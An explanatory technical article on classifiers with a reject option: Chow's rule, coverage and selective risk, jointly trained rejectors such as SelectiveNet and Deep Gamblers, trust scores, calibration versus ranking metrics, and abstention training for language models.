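# Reject options and trust scores: deciding when to trust a classifier's prediction

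## What a reject option is

A reject option is a rule that lets a classifier withhold its prediction on some inputs. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or the numerals 0 to 9 for a scanned digit. An ordinary classifier assigns a class to every input, even a smudged or unusual one. When a classifier with a reject option withholds its prediction, the case goes to a person or another system. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives medical diagnosis and engineering as areas where a wrong prediction can have serious consequences. Selective classification, selective prediction and abstention are other names for much the same idea.

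Most classifiers learn from training data, a collection of example inputs, each labeled with its correct class. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its predictions match most of the labels. The aim is for its predictions to be correct on new inputs too. A new input has no label to check the prediction against, so a reject option has to use something a computer can calculate without the label.

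The usual choice is a class probability, the classifier's estimate of how likely each class is for the input at hand. A neural network, which passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic, ends with one raw number $z_j$ for each class $j$. The softmax function then turns these raw numbers into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

With three classes and raw numbers 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability, here 0.844, is its softmax confidence. These numbers have the form of probabilities, since they are positive and sum to 1. But a network may not be right 84% of the time when its softmax confidence is 0.84, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) note in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that some researchers object to reading the numbers that way.

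### A prediction rule and a rule for accepting it

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define a classifier with a reject option as a pair $(h, g)$. The prediction rule $h$ picks a class for the input $x$. The function $g$ attaches a confidence score to that prediction, a number that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be correct. A threshold $\tau$ then settles the outcome:

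$$(h,g)(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } g(x) \ge \tau \\ \text{reject} & \text{if } g(x) < \tau \end{cases}$$

If $g$ is softmax confidence, the input in the example above passes a threshold of 0.8 and fails one of 0.9.

Only the order of the scores matters when deciding which inputs to reject. If we square every softmax confidence, a threshold of 0.81 accepts exactly the inputs that 0.9 accepted before. Geifman and El-Yaniv could therefore use softmax confidence without taking a position on whether it is a true probability.

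An engineer can add $g$ and $\tau$ to a finished classifier, or train the prediction rule and the reject rule together. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that joint training can leave out examples the system would reject anyway, which keeps outliers from distorting the prediction rule. But joint training may help for a different reason. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent advantage of training a large language model to abstain comes largely from better answers, not from better choices about when to abstain. Feng and colleagues had observed something similar for classifiers in 2023. The trust score, the main subject here, is added to a finished classifier and needs no access to its inner workings.

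### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system accepts the classifier's prediction. Selective risk is the error rate among those accepted predictions. Neither is very informative without the other, because a system that accepted only the classifier's most confident prediction would probably have a selective risk of zero but be useless.

Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 inputs wrong, an error rate of 10%. A threshold then rejects 200 inputs, including 80 of the 100 it got wrong. The system now answers 800 inputs and gets 20 of them wrong, so its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 20/800, or 2.5%. Catching those 80 errors also meant rejecting 120 correct predictions, and a person or another system has to handle all 200 rejected inputs.

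To judge whether 2.5% is a good result, we can compare it with what other scores would have achieved with the same 200 rejections. A random score would on average reject 20 errors and 180 correct predictions, leaving 80 errors in 800, which is still 10%. A perfect score would rank all 100 errors below every correct prediction, so rejecting just 100 inputs would bring the selective risk to zero at 90% coverage. Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall from this perfect ordering the selective-classification gap. In the example, the gap at 80% coverage is 2.5 percentage points. Real scores seldom close the gap, partly because some inputs are inherently uncertain. If inputs of a certain kind belong to one class 70% of the time and to another 30% of the time, no score can pick out the 30% in advance.

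Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is any good, also lowers selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured points on such a curve with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their network misclassified about 6.5% of the photographs when it rejected none. When they rejected roughly the 10% with the lowest softmax confidence, the error rate on the rest was 2.6%, and when they rejected about 21%, it was 0.9%. Returns diminished as they rejected more. By my arithmetic, the first ten rejections per hundred photographs removed about four errors, and the next eleven removed fewer than two.

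The choice of score matters too. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared softmax confidence with a score that measures uncertainty by how much the output varies when the same photograph is run through the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with softmax confidence and more than 20% with the other score. On CIFAR-10 the two scores gave nearly identical curves, so a ranking of scores on one dataset may not hold on another.

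### Ambiguity and novelty

A prediction can deserve rejection for two reasons, and Hendrickx and colleagues organize their survey around this distinction. Ambiguity rejection applies where classes overlap, so the input fits more than one of them. Novelty rejection applies where the input resembles nothing in the training data. The distinction goes back at least to a 1993 paper by Dubuisson and Masson. According to *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024), that paper called novelty rejection "distance rejection".

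Handwritten digits provide an example of each. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a way to generate ambiguous digits. A network compresses images of two different digits into short lists of numbers, then blends the lists and reconstructs an image from the blend. The result might be a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9. The researchers gave each image several labels, sampled from the probabilities that a group of existing digit classifiers assigned to it. If half the labels on an image are 4 and half are 9, answering either 4 or 9 is wrong half the time, so it is sensible to reject the image.

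*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) uses pictures of clothing as novel inputs. The networks learn only from clean and ambiguous digits, then receive an image of, for example, a pair of trousers. No digit is correct for that image, so the probabilities of the ten digits are irrelevant.

Ambiguity and novelty also have different causes. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, attribute ambiguity to overlapping classes and wrong labels in the training data, and novelty to rare inputs and changed conditions. Hendrickx and colleagues list broken sensors and inputs designed to mislead the classifier as further causes of novelty. Their ambiguity category is also rather wider than its name suggests, because it includes the errors of a model too simple for its task, such as one that can only draw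 a straight boundary between classes when the true boundary is curved.

More training data can solve the problem of novelty, because an input is no longer novel once the training set contains enough similar ones, but it often doesn't reduce ambiguity. If two diseases look alike on the available measurements, they will still overlap after a million more patients are added. Telling them apart requires another measurement.

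Softmax confidence is much better for detecting ambiguous inputs than novel ones. A threshold on it, according to *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), "rejects uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes". This is because the ten probabilities must sum to 1, so the network has to divide all its probability among the numerals even when the input is the trousers. Softmax also depends only on the differences between the raw numbers, so −6, −8 and −9 produce the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1. If low raw numbers for every class were a sign that none fits, softmax would remove that sign. The threshold will reject the trousers if the network happens to spread its probability evenly over the numerals, but ordinary training does nothing to ensure this.

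A score that counts how many training examples lie near the input has the opposite weakness. It can flag the trousers, but it will probably accept the blended digit if the training data contain plenty of similar blends, because it measures how common an input is regardless of its class.

### Where the idea began

The reject option came from machines for reading printed characters. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published a design for one (reprinted in Agrawala's 1977 anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns*). One intended use was reading numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. A magnet magnetised each character, a read head turned it into an electrical signal, and a separate circuit for each possible character compared the signal with the one that character should produce. With perfect printing and noiseless equipment, the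 right circuit would always give the largest output. Worn print and electrical noise could make a wrong circuit's output the largest, so Chow added another channel for rejecting characters.

One simple version of the rule rejected a character whenever the second-highest output exceeded a set fraction of the highest. Chow also observed that some errors matter more than others. Reading a four as an asterisk may matter less than reading it as a nine. The nine is a plausible amount, and no later step would catch it.

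In Chow's second paper on the subject, from 1970 and also in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, rejected characters go to a second scan or to manual inspection. Chow points out the drawback shown by the numbers in the worked example above, which is that the machine also rejects characters it would have read correctly. Across the two papers, he derives the best possible rule for choosing what to reject when the class probabilities are known, now called Chow's rule. This work covers ambiguity among a known set of characters, but not inputs from outside that set.

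Postal sorting uses the same arrangement on a large scale. In the 1990s, the United States Postal Service's sorting machines could read fewer than half of the addresses they processed, and people at 55 centres around the country deciphered the rest. By 2024 the machines could read about 99%, according to USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024). Even very high coverage can leave people with a lot of work when the volume is large. The one remaining centre, in Salt Lake City, still received about 2.3 million address images a day and had more than 730 employees.

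### Who should judge the prediction

The reject channel in Chow's reader uses the same circuit outputs as the recognition channels, and a threshold on softmax confidence likewise uses the numbers that produced the prediction. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, doubt that these outputs are the best basis for deciding when to trust a prediction: "A classifier may simply not be the best judge of its own trustworthiness." If a network has learned something false about some group of inputs, its confidence on those inputs reflects the same error and may be high where it should be low.

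Jiang and colleagues' trust score instead uses the labelled examples, comparing the input's distance to examples of the predicted class with its distance to examples of any other class. This comparison can expose the network's errors if the two methods tend to go wrong on different inputs, even though the network has already learned from the same examples and on many tasks classifies better than a comparison with nearby examples would. How often their errors differ depends on the data and on how one measures distance. Jiang and colleagues found that the trust score identified correct predictions better than the model's own confidence when inputs had a small or moderate number of features, and that inputs with very many features were harder.

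## When to reject: Chow's rule and ways to approximate it

Whether to reject an input depends on what an error costs and what a rejection costs. Let an error cost 1, a rejection cost $c$ and a correct prediction nothing, and write $P(k \mid x)$ for the probability that input $x$ belongs to class $k$. A system that predicts class $k$ is wrong with probability $1 - P(k \mid x)$, so that is also the expected cost of the prediction. The most probable class is the cheapest one to predict. Chow's rule rejects the input if even that prediction has a higher expected cost than a rejection:

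$$\text{reject } x \quad \text{if} \quad 1 - \max_k P(k \mid x) > c$$

No rule has a lower average loss than Chow's rule. A decision about one input doesn't change the loss on any other, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each input also minimizes the average.

The rule rejects an input when its largest class probability is below $1 - c$. In the three-class example above, that probability was 0.844. If it is a true probability, predicting has an expected cost of 0.156, so the system should predict when a rejection costs 0.2 and reject when it costs 0.1.

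Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) suggest in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss* that, in medicine, $c$ might represent the loss from further tests and delayed treatment. They also interpret $c$ as the highest probability of error that the user will tolerate on a single input.

With two classes, rejection can only help if $c$ is below 1/2. The larger of two probabilities that sum to 1 is at least 1/2, so predicting the more likely class has an expected loss of at most 1/2. With ten classes, the largest probability could be as low as 1/10, so $c$ must be below 9/10.

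*Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) mentions a tighter limit on the rejection cost when one class is rare, equal to the share of the rarest class. If 5% of patients are ill, answering "healthy" every time gives an average loss of 0.05 per patient, compared with 0.1 for rejecting everyone. That is a reason not to reject everyone, but rejecting some patients can still reduce the loss. A patient with an even chance of being ill has an expected loss of 0.5 if classified and 0.1 if rejected.

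Chow's 1970 paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), also connects the error rate to the rejection rate. Raise $c$ from 0.10 to 0.11, and the system starts to accept inputs whose probability of error lies between those two values. Every hundred of them bring about ten or eleven errors. If $R(t)$ is the share of inputs rejected when a rejection costs $t$, and $E(t)$ is the share of all inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong, then

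$$E(t) = -\int_0^t s \, dR(s)$$

The minus sign appears because $R$ falls as $t$ rises. Someone who knows the class probabilities can use the formula to calculate the error rate from the rejection rates, without checking any labels.

By the same reasoning, an engineer who has labelled test data but no true probabilities can keep rejecting predictions until each further rejection removes fewer than $c$ errors. In the CIFAR-10 measurements described earlier, the first ten rejections per hundred photographs removed about 0.4 errors each, and the next eleven removed about 0.15 each. On average, both batches were worth rejecting if $c$ is 0.1, but only the first if $c$ is 0.2.

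### When some errors cost more than others

Chow's reasoning also applies when some errors are worse than others, since the system can still choose the option with the lowest expected loss.

Suppose a missed disease costs 100, a false alarm costs 10 and a review by a doctor costs 4. If $p$ is the probability that the patient has the disease, answering "healthy" has an expected cost of $100p$ and answering "ill" has an expected cost of $10(1-p)$. The first is below 4 when $p$ is below 0.04, and the second is below 4 when $p$ is above 0.6. Between those values, review has the lowest expected cost.

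| Probability of disease | Cost of "healthy" | Cost of "ill" | Cost of review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 9.9 | 4 | "healthy" |
| 0.05 | 5 | 9.5 | 4 | review |
| 0.30 | 30 | 7 | 4 | review |
| 0.70 | 70 | 3 | 4 | "ill" |

The system refers a patient who is 95% likely to be healthy to a doctor, but diagnoses illness in a patient who is only 70% likely to have it. It needs a separate threshold for each class, because a single threshold on the largest class probability can't reject at 0.95 and accept at 0.70.

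The limit of 1/2 on the cost of a review changes too. Without the option of review, the system would switch from "healthy" to "ill" at $p = 10/110$, or about 0.09, where either answer has an expected cost of 9.1. No patient has a higher expected cost, so a review that cost more than 9.1 would never be worth it. For errors costing $a$ and $b$, the limit is $ab/(a+b)$, which is 1/2 when both cost 1.

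In the example, a review is equally good for every patient, but reviewers probably make more mistakes on some patients than on others. Cortes and colleagues allow for this variation by letting the cost of rejection, $c(x)$, depend on the input, though they keep it constant in most of their analysis.

### Fixing the error rate or the coverage

The rejection cost can be hard to set. A clinic may not know how many unnecessary reviews are as bad as one wrong diagnosis, but it may know that its doctors can review 30 of every 100 cases, or that it can tolerate an error rate of 5%. Either limit can replace the rejection cost. Given the review capacity, the designer fixes the coverage and minimizes the selective risk. Given the tolerable error rate, the designer caps the selective risk at that rate and maximizes the coverage.

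*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) proves that these two versions and Chow's cost-based one all have the same kind of solution. The prediction rule is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which picks the most probable class. The reject rule rejects an input when the probability that this prediction is wrong is above a cut-off, and only the cut-off differs between the three versions.

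If a rule accepted an input with a high probability of error and rejected an equally common one with a lower probability of error, swapping the two would reduce errors without changing coverage. On any input the rule accepts, switching the prediction to the most probable class can't increase the risk.

When several inputs have the same chance of error, a plain threshold may not be able to reach a given coverage exactly. Suppose that of 100 inputs, 50 have a 1% chance of error, 30 have a 10% chance and 20 have a 40% chance, and the target coverage is 70%. A threshold would accept either all or none of the 30 inputs with a 10% chance of error, so the optimal rule accepts the 50 with a 1% chance and a random 20 of those 30. The expected number of errors is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 among the 70 accepted inputs, which gives a selective risk of about 3.6%.

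Now suppose the clinic permits a selective risk of 5%. Accepting all the easy and middling inputs gives 3.5 expected errors in 80, or 4.4%. This is below the limit, so the rule with the highest coverage also accepts one or two of the hard inputs, chosen at random, even though the system has a 40% chance of being wrong on each. This happens because the limit applies to the average risk over accepted inputs. In medicine, that might well be a reason to prefer Chow's version, which limits the risk on every input separately.

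Fixing the error rate or the coverage also implicitly sets a rejection cost. In the example, the 70% coverage target gives the same cut-off as a rejection cost of 0.1, and the 5% error limit gives the same cut-off as a cost of 0.4. If a clinic finds one of these costs absurd, it has probably chosen the wrong target. A separate statistical problem is that a threshold set on a limited number of labelled examples may not keep the error rate within the limit on new inputs.

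### Plugging in estimated probabilities

All three versions need the true class probabilities, which are known only in artificial examples. The most direct approximation is to use a model's estimates in Chow's rule as if they were true, for example by rejecting when softmax confidence is below $1-c$.

An error in the estimated probabilities matters only when it moves an input across the threshold. If $c$ is 0.1, the rule accepts the prediction whether the model puts the largest probability at 0.96 or 0.99. Bartlett and Wegkamp cite a related 2006 result by Herbei and Wegkamp for two classes, which shows that how quickly a plug-in rule's expected loss approaches the optimum depends on the quality of the estimates and on how many inputs have true probabilities near $c$ and $1-c$.

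Chow's rule stops being optimal when enough probability estimates near the threshold are wrong. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed this and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A digit reader might give some fours a probability of 0.95 when the true figure is 0.88, and some nines a probability of 0.88 when the true figure is 0.93. With $c$ at 0.1, the single threshold of 0.9 accepts these fours and rejects these nines, when it should do the opposite. Raising the threshold for fours to 0.96 and lowering the one for nines to 0.87 would correct both errors. This only works for errors that are consistent within a class. If the reader is overconfident about fours in one typeface and underconfident about fours in another, no threshold for fours will fix both.

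### Training the classifier and the reject rule together

A second approach is to include the penalty for rejection in training. The total penalty on the training examples, counting 1 for each error and $c$ for each rejection, is hard to minimize directly because it changes in jumps. A slight adjustment to the model usually leaves every decision the same, so the total can't be used to find which direction of adjustment is better.

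Bartlett and Wegkamp replaced the total with a smoother quantity for two-class problems. Their model produces one number $f(x)$, whose sign gives the class and whose size gives the confidence, and the system rejects inputs for which $f(x)$ is close to zero. If $z$ is $f(x)$ when the true class is positive and $-f(x)$ when it is negative, the loss on an example is

$$\phi(z) = \begin{cases} 1 - \frac{1-c}{c}\,z & \text{if } z < 0 \\ 1 - z & \text{if } 0 \le z < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } z \ge 1 \end{cases}$$

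With $c = 0.1$, the loss is 0 for a confident correct answer ($z=1$), 1 for an undecided one ($z=0$) and 10 for a confident wrong one ($z=-1$). For an input that is positive with probability $q$, setting $f(x)=1$ gives an expected loss of $10(1-q)$, and setting $f(x)=0$ gives a loss of 1. Staying undecided is better than predicting positive when $1-q$ exceeds 0.1, which is Chow's rule. Bartlett and Wegkamp proved that the function with the lowest expected loss always matches Chow's rule, and that a model close to this minimum is also close to the lowest real loss.

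That guarantee applies to a model that can represent any function. Real models can represent only some functions, and a threshold on the classifier's output can then be the wrong way to reject, even after training. Cortes and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional example. In a medical version, patients with a blood measurement above 10 are ill, those between 4 and 10 are healthy, and those below 4 are a mixture of the two. The classifier may use only a single cut-off, so the best choice is 10, and its confidence is the distance from 10. It therefore labels a patient at 2 "healthy" with more confidence than a patient at 9, although the patient at 9 is healthy and the patient at 2 may be ill. Any confidence threshold strict enough to reject the patient at 2 also rejects the one at 9. A separate rule, "reject below 4", rejects only the patient at 2.

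Cortes and colleagues therefore trained two functions together, one to classify and one to reject. They compared this method with the Bartlett and Wegkamp loss on seven small public datasets, at a rejection cost of 0.25. The new method had a lower average cost on six of the seven, and the improvement was statistically significant on five. The largest gain was on the skin dataset, where the average cost fell from 0.158 to 0.043. The new method rejected about 5% of the inputs and got 3% of the rest wrong, while the older method got 13.5% wrong even with its threshold adjusted to reject the same share.

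The new method did worse only on the liver dataset, where it rejected 98% of the inputs. Its average loss there was 0.248, almost the same as the 0.25 it would have had by rejecting everything. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gains came from the reject function, because the two methods learned different classifiers.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) brought joint training to deep networks in *SelectiveNet*. They compare it to preparing for an exam with ten questions, one per course topic, of which each student chooses five. They imply that a student who studies only the five easiest topics will get a higher grade than one who studies all ten. A network that will answer only 70% of its inputs could likewise concentrate on the ones it will answer. The analogy assumes that effort spent on the hard topics comes at the expense of the easy ones, which is plausible for a student with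 limited time but less obvious for a large network.

SelectiveNet has a shared body that feeds three outputs, known as heads. The prediction head gives class probabilities. The selection head gives a number between 0 and 1, and the network answers if the number is high enough. During training the designer chooses a target coverage $\kappa$, and the training procedure minimises

$$\hat r + 32 \, \max(0, \kappa - \hat\varphi)^2$$

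Here $\hat\varphi$ is the average output of the selection head, and $\hat r$ is the average prediction loss, with each example weighted by that output. The second term stops the network from getting a low loss by rejecting nearly everything. If the target is 80% and the average output is 0.7, this term adds 0.32 to the loss.

The third head also predicts the class, but it is used only during training, and its loss covers every training example, including those the selection head rejects. Without this third head, the selection head would settle on an easy subset before the body had learned to tell images apart, and Geifman and El-Yaniv found that the network then overfits to the wrong subset.

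On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet had a selective risk of 2.43% at 90% coverage, compared with 2.89% for softmax confidence on an ordinarily trained network. At 70% coverage, the risks were 0.32% and 0.42%. SelectiveNet therefore reduced risk by 16% and 24%, but that amounts to about four fewer errors per thousand photographs at 90% coverage and fewer than one at 70%. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a separate network for each coverage level. The networks still missed their target coverage by an average of 3.6 percentage points, so the researchers had to set a threshold on the selection head afterwards, using unlabelled images.

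*Deep Gamblers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adds an extra class for abstaining instead of a separate head, and trains the network as if it were betting on a horse race. Each real class is a horse, and the network divides one unit of money among the horses and a reserve, which is the extra class. If each unit bet on the winner pays $o$, the network ends with $o\,p_y + p_0$, where $p_y$ is its bet on the correct class and $p_0$ is the reserve. Training maximises the average logarithm of this amount, which is minus infinity if the network loses everything on even one race.

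Suppose the payoff is 2 and the favourite wins with a probability $q$ above 1/2. The best bet then puts $2q - 1$ on the favourite and keeps $2(1-q)$ in reserve, so the reserve is 0.2 when $q = 0.9$. This reserve is twice the probability of error in Chow's rule, so a perfectly trained network would rank these inputs in the optimal order. According to *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026), the designer tunes the payoff and then sets a threshold on the probability of the extra class.

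### What joint training improves

If a jointly trained system makes fewer errors at the same coverage, it may be choosing better which inputs to reject, or it may just be a better classifier. To separate the two, Feng and colleagues (2023) took networks trained by methods such as SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, ignored the part that had learned when to reject, and ranked the predictions by the classifier's own class scores. This improved the results at every coverage and on every dataset they tried, though it should have made them worse if the learned reject rules had been responsible for the gains. They concluded that joint training had produced a better classifier, and that its reject rule was worse than a plain threshold on that classifier's scores.

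*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) also replaces SelectiveNet's selection head with softmax confidence, with less consistent results. On one of its datasets, at a target coverage of 90%, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 11.4% with its own selection head and 10.4% with softmax confidence. At 85%, the error rates were 8.1% with the selection head and 8.5% with softmax confidence. An ordinarily trained network with a softmax threshold had error rates of 10.3% at 90% coverage and 9.2% at 85%. The margins of error are about 1.4 percentage points, so these figures don't separate the methods, but they suggest that joint training had little room to improve results on this dataset.

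Deep Gamblers did much worse there, with an error rate of 22.0% at 90% coverage. At 99% coverage, when it had rejected almost nothing, its error rate was already 25.5%, compared with 13.7% for the ordinary network. The gap was almost the same size at both coverages, so it came mainly from worse classification.

Researchers who train language models to answer "I don't know" face the same question. The October 2026 study *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* gives a formula that separates the two contributions exactly. If $r_0$ is the error rate before any abstention and $\varphi$ is the coverage, the selective risk is

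$$r = \frac{r_0}{\varphi} - A - \frac{1-\varphi}{\varphi}\,D$$

$A$ measures how much training improved the answers. It is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of correct answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. $D$ measures how well the model abstains. It is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, the classifier didn't change, so $A$ is 0. The classifier got 80 of the 200 rejected inputs wrong, so $D$ is 0.4, and the formula gives 0.125 − 0 − 0.25 × 0.4, or 2.5% as before.

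The study applied the formula to TruthRL, a method that trains a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, the original model got 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined to answer wrong. For a threshold on the probability that the original model assigned to its own answer, the figure was 59.5%. A threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers to a question differ in meaning, reached 84.6% without abstention training. TruthRL's remaining advantage was in $A$, where it gained about five correct answers per hundred questions answered.

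The researchers then trained models only for accuracy and added a confidence threshold afterwards. The confidence score came from a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal numbers to estimate whether its answer is correct. At the same coverage, the average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other abstention-training methods. The lead over TruthRL came entirely from one of the three models, Qwen3-8B, where it was 5 points. On the other two, TruthRL was slightly ahead on average. These results are good evidence that training for accuracy and adding a threshold can match abstention training, but weaker evidence that it is better in general.

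Coverage, the share of questions a model answers, is easier to control with a confidence threshold than with a reward for abstaining. By Chow's reasoning, TruthRL's rewards should lead a model to answer whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. Changing the reward for abstaining to 0.5 should raise that figure to 75%, and changing it to −0.5 should lower it to 25%. Yet coverage changed by less than 5 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. In one of these, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the trivia questions, coverage was 72.7%, 72.7% and 73.9% under the three rewards. Adjusting the reward therefore wouldn't get a model like this to answer half of the questions, whereas moving a confidence threshold would, and it takes only a moment.

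### Adding a score to a frozen classifier

The third replacement for the true probabilities is a separate score, calculated for each prediction without changing the classifier. The trust score is one example. In Hendrickx and colleagues' terms, it is a dependent rejector, because it evaluates a prediction the classifier has already made. A separated rejector screens the inputs first and passes on only those it accepts. The classifier then doesn't have to run on rejected inputs, but the rejector has no information about the classifier's mistakes, and Hendrickx and colleagues find that it usually serves only to catch novel inputs.

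A frozen classifier also changes what the score should measure. Chow's rule assumes that the system will predict the most probable class, and a real classifier sometimes predicts another one. If $h(x)$ is the class it actually predicts, the expected cost of accepting is $1 - P(h(x) \mid x)$, and the best rule for this classifier is

$$\text{reject } x \quad \text{if} \quad 1 - P(h(x) \mid x) > c$$

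A network might classify a digit as a nine with a softmax confidence of 0.95 when the digit is actually a four with probability 0.9. At a rejection cost of 0.2, Chow's original rule would accept the digit because its most likely class has a probability of 0.9. The plug-in rule would also accept it because it uses the network's softmax confidence. But the probability that the digit is a nine is at most 0.1, so accepting the network's prediction has an expected cost of at least 0.9. The trust score can catch this error if the training examples closest to the digit are mostly fours.

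A ratio of distances isn't a probability, so the threshold is no longer $1-c$. The designer has to find it with labelled examples, for instance by rejecting until each further rejection removes fewer than $c$ errors on average. This works as well as thresholding the true probability if the score ranks the inputs correctly, but changing the threshold can't fix a wrong ranking.

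## Why a calibrated confidence can still rank errors badly

Confidence scores are often tested for calibration, which means that a share $p$ of the predictions with confidence $p$ are correct. For example, a calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the inputs where its confidence is 0.8. A reject option instead needs wrong predictions to score lower than correct ones. A score can do either well and still be useless at the other.

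Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, with more weight on bins that hold more predictions.

### The right order with the wrong numbers

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) gives an example with two imaginary classifiers that always make the same predictions. The first classifier's confidence $p$ is exactly the probability that its prediction is correct, and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second reports $0.9 + 0.1p$, so its confidence is at least 0.9 even when the prediction is certain to be wrong. In a simulation with 10,000 predictions, the first had an ECE of 0.02 and the second 0.45.

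The two classifiers are equally good at choosing what to reject. To accept the most confident 20% of predictions, a designer would set the threshold at 0.8 for the first and 0.98 for the second. Both systems then accept the same inputs, and about 10% of the accepted predictions are wrong.

Calibration does matter if the threshold is calculated from the cost of a rejection. If that cost is 0.2, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 0.8. The first classifier would then accept the best 20% of its predictions, while the second would accept all of them, including the half that are wrong. Setting the threshold from labelled examples avoids this problem.

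### The right numbers with no order

Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time, and we replace every confidence with 0.9. The new score is perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the predictions with confidence 0.9 are correct. But correct and wrong predictions all get the same score, so a system that had to reject 5% of inputs could only pick them at random. The error rate on the rest would still be 10% on average.

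Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that many popular calibration methods made a network's correct and wrong predictions harder to tell apart. One was label smoothing, which trains the network towards a probability somewhat below 1 for the labelled class. According to Zhu and colleagues, such methods often reduce overconfidence just by bringing average confidence into line with accuracy. For example, if a network is right 90% of the time but its average confidence is 0.97, lowering its confidence on correct predictions will correct the average, but will also bring their confidence closer to that of the wrong predictions.

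### Measuring the order

The error AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score that orders them perfectly has an error AUROC of 1, and a random or constant score has 0.5. In the simulation by Bernhardt and colleagues, both classifiers had an error AUROC of 0.82, even though their ECEs were very different.

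Another common measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average selective risk over all coverages. It depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the score. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that an ensemble of networks usually classifies better than a single network, so its curve will be lower even if the ensemble is no better at detecting its own errors. They therefore prefer the error AUROC for comparing scores.

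To allow for accuracy, researchers can subtract the area that a perfect ordering would give. If a classifier is right on a share $a$ of inputs and the system accepts a share $c$, the highest possible selective accuracy (1 minus selective risk) is

$$\overline{\text{acc}}(a, c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

A classifier with 90% accuracy gets 90 of every 100 inputs right. At 95% coverage, the system accepts 95 of them, so it must accept at least five errors, and its selective accuracy can't exceed 90/95, or 94.7%. The selective-classification gap from the first section is the difference between this limit and the actual selective accuracy. Averaging the gap over all coverages gives the excess area under the risk-coverage curve.

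Subtracting the best possible area removes only part of the effect of accuracy. If a classifier has accuracy $a$, a random score has a selective accuracy of $a$ at every coverage, and its excess area is $-a \ln a$. This is 0.049 for a 95% accurate classifier and 0.179 for an 80% accurate one, although the score is equally useless in both cases.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose a fourth measure, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). It replaces selective risk with the share of all inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong, the quantity $E$ in Chow's formula above. Averaging that share over all coverages is the same as asking how often a randomly chosen input is wrong and also ranks above another randomly chosen input. If $u$ is the error AUROC, then

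$$\text{AUGRC} = a(1-a)(1-u) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The first term comes from pairs in which a wrong prediction ranks above a correct one. The second comes from pairs of wrong predictions, where one has to rank above the other whichever score is used.

Suppose classifier A gets 5% of inputs wrong and assigns confidence scores at random. Classifier B gets 20% wrong, but its scores divide the inputs into a confident half with 5% errors and a doubtful half with 35% errors. Within each half, the scores rank inputs at random.

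| Measure | A | B | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.73 | B |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | 0.050 | 0.096 | A |
| Excess over perfect ordering | 0.049 | 0.075 | A |
| AUGRC | 0.025 | 0.063 | A |

B has the better score, and only the error AUROC reflects that. But A is the better system to use, because its selective risk is 5% at every coverage, while B's is 5% up to 50% coverage and higher beyond that. The error AUROC would therefore mislead someone choosing between systems, and the other three metrics would mislead someone choosing between scores. This problem disappears when both scores are applied to the same classifier's predictions on the same data, because accuracy is then equal.

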